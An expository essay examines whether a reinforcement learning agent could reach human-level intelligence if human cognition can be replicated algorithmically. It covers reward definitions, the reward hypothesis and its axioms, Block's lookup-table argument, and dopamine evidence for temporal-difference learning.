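# Whether a reinforcement learning agent can reach human-level intelligence if human cognition can be replicated algorithmically

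## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, using a number called the reward to measure how well it is doing. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to fly model helicopters, and to train language models. Whether it could also produce a machine as intelligent as a human is an open question. The replication argument for a positive answer is that people are themselves reinforcement learning agents and an algorithm can replicate human cognition, so a reinforcement learning algorithm with human-level intelligence exists. Several of the argument's terms have more than one meaning, and what it proves depends on which meanings one chooses.

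### The reinforcement learning problem

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions based on its history. One example is a person who has just bought a houseplant of a species she does not know. Every morning she looks at the leaves and feels the soil, then waters the plant, fertilises it or leaves it alone. The environment is whatever she acts on and gets observations from, here the pot, the roots and the weather. Her daily reward might be 1 if the plant is healthy, 2 if it is in flower and 0 if it is dead. Rewards can also be negative. In an example from TNW (2022), a self-driving system receives −1 for hitting a wall and +1 for safely passing another car.

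Her history is the sequence of observations and actions so far, with each morning's reward counted as part of what she observes:

$$h_t = o_1 a_1 o_2 a_2 \dots a_{t-1} o_t$$

A policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives her action for each history. She needs the whole history because she cannot tell from damp soil this morning how much water reached the roots last week. Most textbook work avoids this problem by assuming that the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. Leike (2016) drops this assumption in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Majeed (2021) also drops it in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that people cannot revisit their past or rely on their latest observation alone.

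The return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards weighted less. If $r_t$ is the reward on day $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, the discounted return from day $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Suppose steady watering keeps the plant healthy indefinitely and earns a reward of 1 each day, while a heavy dose of fertiliser makes it flower for three days, earning 2 each day, and then kills it. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted reward is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ for watering and $2(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 5.42$ for fertilising. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the totals are 2 and 3.5, so fertilising is the better policy.

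The reinforcement learning problem is to choose actions that maximise expected return in an environment. It is hard because the agent starts out ignorant of the environment. Leike contrasts this with planning, where the planner already has a true description of the environment and only has to compute the best policy. The plant's owner must find out what fertiliser does by trying it, and such exploration can lead an agent into traps from which it cannot recover. An algorithm's sample complexity is the amount of experience it needs to reach a given level of performance. Formally, it is an upper bound on the number of steps at which the algorithm does noticeably worse than the best policy, and the bound must hold with high probability.

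"Water whenever the soil has been dry for two days" is a policy, and a gardener could follow it for years without learning anything. A reinforcement learning algorithm is a procedure that improves a policy by using the rewards its actions bring. Engineers can run such an algorithm, keep the resulting policy, and switch the learning off. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react to any history. He answered that the rules of operation stay constant, and that learning changes less pretentious rules with only "an ephemeral validity". In reinforcement learning, the algorithm stays fixed while it changes the policy.

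### Three steps and their ambiguities

Written out, the replication argument has three steps:

1. A human being is a reinforcement learning agent.
2. An algorithm can replicate human cognition.
3. So some algorithm is a reinforcement learning agent with human-level intelligence.

This wording is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed below puts forward all three steps together. The usual argument for step 2 is that brains are physical systems and that, by the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

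"Reinforcement learning agent" has at least three meanings. A *rewarded agent* is anything that acts in an environment that gives rewards, even a timer that waters a plant every Sunday. A *reward maximiser* is anything whose behaviour maximises some reward. A *reward learner* is anything that changes its policy in response to the rewards it gets.

Maximising reward and learning are different things, and an agent can do either without the other. A planner with a perfect description of the environment maximises reward but learns nothing. The programmer Curt Welch describes the reverse case in *A Response to Ben Goertzel's blog post on Reinforcement Learning* (2009), where he imagines a dog whose master has trained it with treats. The master tells the dog to stay beside a large heap of treats, then signals it to roll over. The dog rolls over, although the heap is worth far more than the usual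 treat, because past rewards shaped its habits and it has no experience of heaps.

| Meaning | When a person is one | What step 3 then amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded agent | As soon as someone attaches rewards to what happens to the person | Some program with human-level intelligence acts in an environment that pays reward |
| Reward maximiser | If some reward makes the person's behaviour come out as the best possible | Some program with human-level intelligence behaves in a way that maximises some reward |
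| Reward learner | If rewards change what the person does later | Some program with human-level intelligence changes its behaviour in response to reward |

The claim that people are rewarded agents is nearly empty. Calling them reward maximisers adds little, because nothing restricts the choice of reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016) grants that one can model any behaviour as following a reward function, and adds that simpler principles might describe people better. Of the three claims, experiments could disprove only the claim that people are reward learners.

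"Replicate" is just as loose. It could mean copying a person's behaviour by any means. Turing's imitation game tests for this kind of replica: an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that a digital computer, which moves in discrete steps, could not imitate a nervous system that varies continuously. Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine, computing π. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a probability of 0.55 for 3.14 and less for the others. An interrogator would then find the two machines very hard to tell apart. So a behavioural replica needs the right distribution of responses, but it need not match a person's exact words on a given occasion.

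A program might instead copy an adult's internal process, the steps by which the person gets from history to action. A full simulation of an adult brain would do this. It would have human-level intelligence as soon as someone switched it on, because it would start with everything the adult had learned. Any rewards that shaped that intelligence came to the original person years earlier, so training by reward would contribute nothing to the program's success.

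The program might instead copy a newborn's learning system. It would not be intelligent at the start and would have to become so through training. It would reach an adult's level only if it got something like an upbringing, which the three steps do not mention.

The inference is that if a person has some property and a program replicates the person, the program has that property too. This holds only for properties that the replica copies. A behavioural replica has every property that consists purely in behaviour, so it is a rewarded agent and a reward maximiser if the person is. Whether it also learns depends on what "learns from reward" means. An enormous table could list, for every history that a person could have in a lifetime, what the person would do next. Its output after a run of punishments would differ from its output after a run of rewards, exactly as the person's would, but nothing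 in the table would ever change. If "learns from reward" describes a mechanism, the inference therefore requires a program that replicates the process behind the person's behaviour.

A worse mistake is to switch meanings partway through the argument, from "maximises some reward" to "learns from reward". Someone might defend step 1 by noting that some reward function fits whatever people do, then take step 3 to mean that an algorithm can become as intelligent as a person by learning from reward. The argument is valid if it keeps one meaning throughout and the replica preserves the property in question.

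The argument then shows that a suitable program exists, but not how to find it. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than $10^9$ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. There are $2^{10^9}$ ways to fill a store of that size, a number about 300 million decimal digits long. If Turing was right, at least one of them is a program that can do this.

Leike calls a machine "human-level" if it can learn to do every task humans can do, at least as well as they do. No single person can do all of those tasks, so a replica of one person could not either. The replication argument supports a more modest standard, which is the competence of an ordinary adult over the ordinary range of tasks, mistakes included, together with the ability to learn new ones. Breadth is essential to this standard. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, lacked that breadth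 and could not play chess. Majeed requires a single agent to cover almost every domain with virtually no retraining in between. Speed of learning is a further standard. A machine that matched an adult only after a thousand lifetimes of practice would perform at human level, but its sample complexity, the amount of experience it needs to learn, would be far worse than a person's.

### What the stronger conclusion needs

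Most people interested in the argument want to know whether training by reward will produce human-level intelligence, which the argument does not address. It will do so only if people learn from reward, the replica contains what people are born with, the environment provides what a childhood and a culture provide, and someone can find the algorithm and has the resources to run it.

The claim that people learn from reward leaves open how much of their intelligence they acquire that way. Even committed advocates of reinforcement learning attribute some of it to other mechanisms. Hibbard, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, calls reinforcement learning essential to intelligence and describes the brain as a set of interacting learning processes, each with its own reinforcement value. Some processes are reinforced for meeting physical needs, and others for accurately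 predicting what the senses will detect next. Yet Hibbard also says the brain memorises experiences by a fast mechanism that is not reinforcement learning. If much of what matters in human intelligence came through such mechanisms, it would still be true that people learn from reward, but that would give the argument little support.

The innate part may be large. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) notes that people learn to play an unfamiliar video game competently within a few minutes, or a handful of attempts. It proposes that they rely on intuitive theories, rich causal models of objects and other agents that they bring to the game. To the extent that evolution supplied such models, or the biases that let children form them quickly, a program without them does not replicate a newborn and may need vastly more experience.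 Motives can be innate too. The talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1* cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that brain-like algorithms could be put on a chip with no inherent motivation towards compassion. A partial replica might therefore match people in intelligence but have different motives.

Human intelligence also depends on upbringing. People learn in surroundings that other people designed, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) adds that they also learn from others' demonstrations and from explanations in language. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020), likewise counts social interaction as a key part of human learning, and one that reinforcement learning research could still borrow from. Hibbard argues that most of the reinforcement for learning language has to come from other, "teacher" brains. A faithful replica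 of a newborn, alone in an empty simulated room, would not grow into an intelligent adult, and neither would a real newborn in the same conditions.

The last requirement distinguishes computable behaviour from learnable behaviour, which discussions of the argument tend to conflate. A behaviour is computable if a program could produce it given enough time and memory, and learnable if an algorithm could acquire it from a feasible amount of experience and computation. The replication argument concerns computability. It can be strengthened by pointing to evolution, which did produce human intelligence. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) accepts evolution as proof that reward can do this in principle, but warns that a pure reward approach has "some very hefty requirements" in practice. *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* raises a different doubt that the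 three steps do not address: whether human researchers are capable of designing good enough reinforcement learning agents.

### Where the argument comes from

Early versions of both premises appear in the founding documents of artificial intelligence. Turing estimated that sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write an adult mind by hand, and suggested writing a child's mind and educating it instead. He hoped the child brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the child machine would be a replica of a newborn mind. His scheme for teaching it is recognisably reinforcement learning, in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward signal makes them more likely. He built one such machine and taught it a few things, but thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count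 as a real success. He also argued that if the teacher has no other means of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Picking one word out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no signals, so a pupil with no other clue would need some 2,000 of them to learn a poem of 200 words. Turing's own example was a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by such guessing, with a blow for every "no". He concluded that reward could be "at best" a part of teaching, alongside "unemotional" channels through which the teacher gives orders in a language.

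The premise that human cognition can be replicated algorithmically is older than any working program that could have supported it. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) rests on the conjecture that every aspect of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so exactly that "a machine can be made to simulate it". The workshop it proposed, held at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, launched artificial intelligence as a field. The organisers were cautious about trial and error. Marvin Minsky described a machine that learns from a signal of success or failure, and expected it to advance only by "painfully slow steps" unless it could form abstractions from what it senses. John McCarthy thought that trial and error applied directly to senses and muscles would never lead to very complicated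 behaviour, and that it had to operate at a higher level, on conjectures the machine frames in something like language. Nathaniel Rochester saw two routes to a machine with originality, copying the way the brain does it or writing a program for some class of real problems. He believed that either would probably succeed in the end, but would not guess how many "years or generations" that might take. McCarthy and colleagues also observed that a machine can solve any problem whose answers it can check by trying every possible answer in order, but that this is inefficient. They were confident that a solution existed but did not know how much work it would take to find, and the replication argument still leaves that unknown.

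Modern writers come closest to the argument when they treat the brain as a working example. In a 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote that at a high level the brain looks like a sensible design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a reinforcement learning system underneath. That system uses a form of temporal difference learning, which corrects predictions of future reward when events turn out better or worse than predicted. In reply to a reader, Legg called this "a good hint to AGI designers" and said that each such hint shrinks the space "in which a working design is known to exist". He could assume that a working design exists because brains do. But he was looking for design advice and did not deduce anything about reinforcement learning in general. He described the cortex as the really hard part and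 the search for the right algorithms as the main question. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the brain guided early deep learning but lost influence around 2020 as researchers came to prefer simple general-purpose methods. *Reward is enough* (2021) suggested that powerful reinforcement learning agents could constitute a solution to AGI. Its hypothesis is about what maximising reward demands of an agent, not about copying people.

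The AI researcher Ben Goertzel denied that people are reinforcement learning systems. Welch replied bluntly that human intelligence is an advanced reinforcement learning process "and that's all it is". Werbos, in *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind*, claimed only that the mammal brain is "something like" a reinforcement learning system, and did not mean the kind of reinforcement that B. F. Skinner's psychology made famous. In a newsgroup thread about Goertzel's post, Tyler (2009) called the denial unrealistic and tried to settle the matter by definition, arguing that the term should mean a system that learns using one or more scalar reward signals. Under that definition, whether Goertzel is right depends on how brains work. If the term instead covers anything whose behaviour maximises some reward, he is wrong by definition, because his opponents can choose a reward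 that fits whatever people do.

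## A reward written to fit any given behaviour

The easiest way to make the replication argument succeed is to choose the reward last. Suppose someone already has an algorithmic replica of a person, in the form of a deterministic policy $\rho$ that a computer can run. Given any history $h_t$, it outputs the one action $\rho(h_t)$ that the person would take. Now put another agent in the same environment and pay it 1 whenever its action matches the replica's and 0 otherwise:

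$$r_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \rho(h_t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The person never received these ones and zeros, so $\rho$ skips over them when it reads the history.

The reward at each step is at most 1, so no policy can have a return above $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that follows $\rho$ receives 1 at every step and reaches that limit, so the replica is an optimal policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is 10. An agent that departs from $\rho$ only on its first action gets 9, and one that departs only on its second gets 9.1. Any other optimal policy must choose the same actions as $\rho$ on every history it reaches with positive probability.

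In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) construct such a reward for policies that depend only on the current state, giving +1 when the agent's action matches the policy and −1 when it does not. They conclude that if a goal is just a desired policy of this kind, some reward expresses it. So the replication argument is sound if "reinforcement learning agent" means a reward maximiser, because a replica, if one exists, maximises some reward.

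### Behaviour with an element of chance

People may act differently in the same situation. Suppose that on identical mornings, the replica waters the plant with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it alone. Giving the agent a reward of 1 for matching an action drawn from the replica each morning would favour the wrong policy. An agent that copies the replica's odds matches it with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, while an agent that always waters matches it with probability 0.7. Expected reward is an average over the actions an agent might take, so a mixture of actions can never have a higher expected reward than the best action in it.

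A reward of 1 for any action that the replica might take makes the replica optimal, but it also makes always watering optimal. A better solution is to include the string of random digits that the replica uses in the agent's observations. A program that acts at random is a deterministic function of its history and that string, so the original proof then applies unchanged.

Another way is to change what the agent maximises. Some algorithms add an entropy bonus, which is larger the more evenly an agent spreads its choices. If the reward for action $a$ is the logarithm of the replica's probability of choosing it, the expected reward plus the bonus at each step is

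$$\sum_a \pi(a|h)\log \rho(a|h) - \sum_a \pi(a|h)\log \pi(a|h) = -\sum_a \pi(a|h)\log\frac{\pi(a|h)}{\rho(a|h)}$$

The right-hand side is never above zero, and equals zero only when the agent's probabilities are the same as the replica's. An agent that always waters scores $\log 0.7$, about −0.36.

### Why this proves little

The proof doesn't require the replica to be intelligent. The same construction makes an optimal policy out of a timer that waters the plant every Sunday, or a stone that never does anything. It also rewards the agent for reproducing a person's mistakes, such as forgetting the plant for a week.

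Computing the reward also requires running the replica at every step. Anyone able to set up this training therefore already has a program with human-level intelligence, and the training could at best produce a second one.

A learner that started from nothing might not manage even that. Suppose it receives one yes-or-no observation per second and keeps a table with a separate entry for every history. After 30 observations there are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, possible sequences, and the right action could depend on which one occurred. If there were only two actions, one try would settle each entry, but the learner would still need about a thousand years to go through all the sequences at 30 seconds each and learn to imitate half a minute of behaviour. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, cite this growth in the number of histories as a reason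 to doubt that rewards depending on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning.

An algorithm that generalises from one history to similar ones could do far better. How much better depends on what regularities the behaviour has and whether the algorithm can learn them, and the proof assumes nothing about either. Learning from the reward is also inefficient because the learner finds out only whether its action was right, like Turing's pupil guessing the text of "Casabianca" from yes-or-no answers. Someone who owns a replica could show the learner the right action instead.

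*Reward is enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, concedes that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, and gives the example of rewarding a system for each grammatical sentence it produces. The paper proposes something "much stronger", that intelligence arises as a by-product of pursuing any of many ordinary rewards, such as a squirrel's relief from hunger, in a sufficiently rich environment. A reward written to fit a behaviour is no evidence for that, because all the intelligence was in the reward function from the start.

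### Block's lookup table

If the table learner had unlimited time and finished, it would be a machine that philosophers have argued about for decades. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines a list of every typed conversation that fits into an hour and in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, and its compilers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth. Block extends the idea to a robot that acts as a person would in every situation, arguing that sense organs need only finite precision.

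Such a machine would pass Turing's test, but Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the people who wrote its list did all the thinking. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. If Block is right, two systems can behave identically in all circumstances even though only one is intelligent.

An obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block uses a rough figure of $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation contains perhaps a hundred sentences, so there are about $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, since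 a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes an objection that bears more directly on the matching reward. Suppose a computer converts a working model of a mind into a table by automatic rules, so that nobody writes the replies. McDermott argues that the table is an optimised version of the model, and that anyone who credits the model with mental states should credit the table with them too. A table that an agent learned from a replica would be much like this, since nobody wrote its entries. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

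Block's view would also challenge the usual defence of the replication argument's second premise, which appeals to physical simulation. Block imagines a computer that tracks every elementary particle in someone's body to control a robot that behaves exactly as that person would. Block thinks this computer is not intelligent either, because it computes trajectories to mimic a person doing philosophy and does no philosophy itself. On that view, a perfect physical simulation would reproduce human behaviour without human intelligence.

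Whether the process matters depends on what "human-level" means. If it means an ordinary adult's competence, the table qualifies for as long as its entries last, and Block points out that human lives are finite too. If it means that the machine thinks, understands or goes on learning from reward, the process does matter. It also matters to engineers, because nobody can store $10^{1500}$ conversations, and any machine that people could build would have to replace nearly all of the table with computation.

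### Whether human goals fit one reward

A reward written to match a person's behaviour fits everything the person does, including lapses, so it may not reflect what the person wants. Someone who forgets to water a plant can still want it to live. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. This hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, while the claim in *Reward is enough* is about the abilities an agent develops in pursuing any one of those goals.

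Most work on the hypothesis assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. Abel and colleagues consider a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward for an agent to maximise. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

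A version of one of their examples uses only the houseplant. Its owner can water it or leave it alone each morning and each evening, and wants to water it exactly once a day, at either time. The state is only the time of day. Let $m_w$ and $m_l$ be the rewards for watering and leaving in the morning, and $e_w$ and $e_l$ the corresponding rewards in the evening. Each policy's return is then a fixed multiple of its value in the table.

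| Policy | Acceptable? | Value of one day |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the morning only | Yes | $m_w + \gamma e_l$ |
| Water in the evening only | Yes | $m_l + \gamma e_w$ |
| Water at both times | No | $m_w + \gamma e_w$ |
| Never water | No | $m_l + \gamma e_l$ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to $m_w + m_l + \gamma(e_w + e_l)$, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are.

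Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share that could fell as the policies in a set became more varied. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise.

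The houseplant problem is easy to fix. If the evening state records whether the owner watered that morning, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite in the evening expresses the goal. No reward could express it before because the state left out this information, which the goal depends on.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to represent it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a history or a gamble over several histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, its prospects are always preferable. The reward hypothesis then holds if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

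1. Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
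5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two prospects multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and guarantee a utility function $u$ such that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility. The fifth lets one build up the utility a step at a time. If $t$ is a step and $h$ the history that follows it,

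$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

so the reward $r$ and the discount $\gamma$ depend only on the step itself. The discount may differ from step to step.

Preferences that satisfy only the first four axioms can still be expressed as a single reward if the reward can depend on the whole history. If the reward at each step equals the increase in the utility of the history so far, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The houseplant goal breaks the fifth axiom because watering the plant in the morning reverses the owner's preference about watering it in the evening. Many human wants behave the same way, such as the desire for lunch, which goes away after eating. These violations come from an incomplete description of the state, and a fuller description can often fix them.

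Failures of the other axioms are more serious. The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays \$1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance as well.

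Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Someone who chooses inconsistently may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This distinction protects the hypothesis, but it means a person's choices are no longer a reliable guide to the reward they are supposed to be maximising.

### Other ways to describe a goal

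Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that the field should reconsider. Their main worry is the completeness axiom, which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. A reward function has to put all outcomes on one scale, but happiness and justice may not be comparable, and neither may a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They do not reject reward, but they ask researchers to know what the five axioms rule out and to be open to other ways of describing goals.

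The other two assumptions bear on the first premise of the replication argument. One is the habit of modelling environments in detail and agents hardly at all. Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent, so calling a person a reinforcement learning agent compares them with something the field has not defined. The other is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. An agent with the matching reward learns in this sense, because it has nothing left to learn once it matches the replica. *Three Dogmas* proposes studying learning as continual adaptation instead, which is closer to what people do.

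Hamidi and Deacon (2025) take the criticism further in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, arguing that an animal's drives are mostly limits to stay within and that such goals can violate independence. Suppose foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, while staying put brings neither. If the animal can tolerate an expected risk of at most 1%, its best policy is to forage with probability one half. A single reward might represent this goal by subtracting a fixed penalty from the food for each percentage point of risk. But with a penalty below 5 the animal should always forage, with a penalty above 5 it never should, and at exactly 5 all policies tie, so no penalty makes foraging with probability one half the single best policy. If the animal could see the result of a coin toss, a reward for foraging on heads and staying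 put on tails could reproduce the behaviour, but it would not represent the goal.

Their case against completeness is weaker. They point out that grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches and that there is no fact about which is better. But a comparison between organisms does not show that any one organism, or any one person, has incomplete preferences.

*Three Dogmas* had also pointed to limits on particular kinds of goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express goals with several objectives, goals that involve caution about risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Abel and colleagues had given counterexamples. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) instead narrows the independence axiom so that it applies to chance events in the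 environment but not to the agent's own randomising. Entropy bonuses then follow from the axioms rather than violating them.

Abel and Ho, who helped write *Three Dogmas*, have since given a more general account. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it induces to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same if they rank policies in the same way. On this account, reward is one of many languages for goals. The paper lists several that can express more than a Markov reward can, including constraints, aversion to risk and formulas of temporal logic, which can state that one thing must happen before another. Markov rewards have the great advantage of being easy to compute with, because an algorithm can work out the value of a state from the values of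 the states that follow it. The matching reward loses that advantage because it has to depend on the entire history to be able to express every behaviour.

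## Dopamine signals and choice experiments as evidence that people learn from reward

An algorithm that estimates a state's value from the values of the states that follow it can learn before the final outcome. Some brain cells seem to help animals learn in the same way. Their firing is the best-known evidence that people are reward learners, which is the first premise of the replication argument in its strong sense.

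### Temporal-difference learning

The value $V(s)$ of a state $s$ is the return an agent expects from that state onwards. Temporal-difference learning improves each estimate by comparing it with a slightly later one. If the agent receives reward $r$ on its way from state $s$ to state $s'$, the error in its earlier estimate is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The agent then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate.

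Suppose a tone always comes shortly before a drop of juice with a reward of 1, nothing of value follows the juice, and the learning rate is 0.1. The tone starts with a value of 0. On the first trial the error is 1, so the tone's value rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. After $n$ trials the value is $1 - 0.9^n$, which is about 0.88 after twenty trials.

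The tone also produces an error of its own. If tones are rare and come at random, the silence before them has a value near 0, so the agent's estimate jumps when a tone begins. Ignoring the small discount between tone and juice, the errors are:

| Trial | Error at the tone | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 1 |
| After twenty trials | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| After twenty trials, but no juice comes | 0.88 | −0.88 |

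A light that regularly came before the tone would also gain value, even though no juice followed it directly. Credit for the reward passes back, one step at a time, to the earliest event that predicts it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought the method into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. Data on how animals learn predictions had inspired it, so its fit to animal behaviour was not very surprising, but its fit to single neurons was a surprise.

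### The match with dopamine

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the temporal-difference error with recordings from monkeys' midbrain neurons. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of the brain involved in motivation and goal-directed behaviour. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate at exactly the time the juice would have come. These three results match the three rows of the table, except that the monkey had learned more thoroughly than an agent does in twenty trials at a learning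 rate of 0.1.

Each of these responses appeared in 55% to 80% of the neurons. A morsel of apple caused much the same bursts as juice, while puffs of air and drops of salt water caused none. The theory also explains why, in conditioning, a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that is then added to the light. The light already predicts the food fully, so there is no error to learn from.

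Schultz and colleagues also cite more direct evidence that dopamine causes learning, which a match between dopamine neurons' firing and a formula does not show. Rats will press a bar to stimulate their dopamine pathways electrically, often choosing this over food or sex. Animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) describes a new experiment as confirming that dopamine drives learning through a prediction error, not by making the reward seem more valuable.

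In a 2009 post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?*, Shane Legg noted evidence for three different kinds of temporal-difference learning in the brain. He expected neuroscientists to settle the details "in the next year or so", but the picture became more complicated.

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons differ in how optimistic their reward predictions are. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and to nothing otherwise. A standard learner's estimate settles around 0.5, just as it would for a certain reward of 0.5. A learner that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles around 0.75, where $3 \times 0.25$ balances $1 \times 0.75$. With the weights reversed, it settles around 0.25. A population of learners with different weightings can therefore distinguish a gamble from a certain reward. *Asymmetric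 and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the evidence that dopamine neurons form such a population. The neurons differ both in how heavily they weigh good and bad surprises and in how large a reward must be to count as a good surprise. These two differences are correlated, and researchers can work out the distribution of rewards from the neurons' combined activity. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in single neurons at the front of the primate brain.

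### Learning backwards from rewards

Other findings were harder to explain with reward prediction errors. *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, a feature in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes a 2019 experiment in which mice moved through a virtual maze. Some of their dopamine neurons responded to what the mice saw and others to how they moved. Nathaniel Daw, who worked on the study, had assumed that ordinary prediction errors would explain the data. He has since proposed that each neuron computes an error from its own small share of the brain's inputs. Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington think that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. Erin Calipari's group found that dopamine levels were highest in response to novel events.

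The most direct challenge came from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns how much reward follows a cue. Jeong and colleagues propose instead that when something important happens, the animal searches its memory for what came before. If a cue comes before every reward, but only one cue in ten is followed by a reward, the forward association (from cue to reward) is 10% and the backward association (from reward to cue) is 100%. An animal that knows how often cues and rewards occur can convert one into the other by Bayes' rule. On this theory, known as ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

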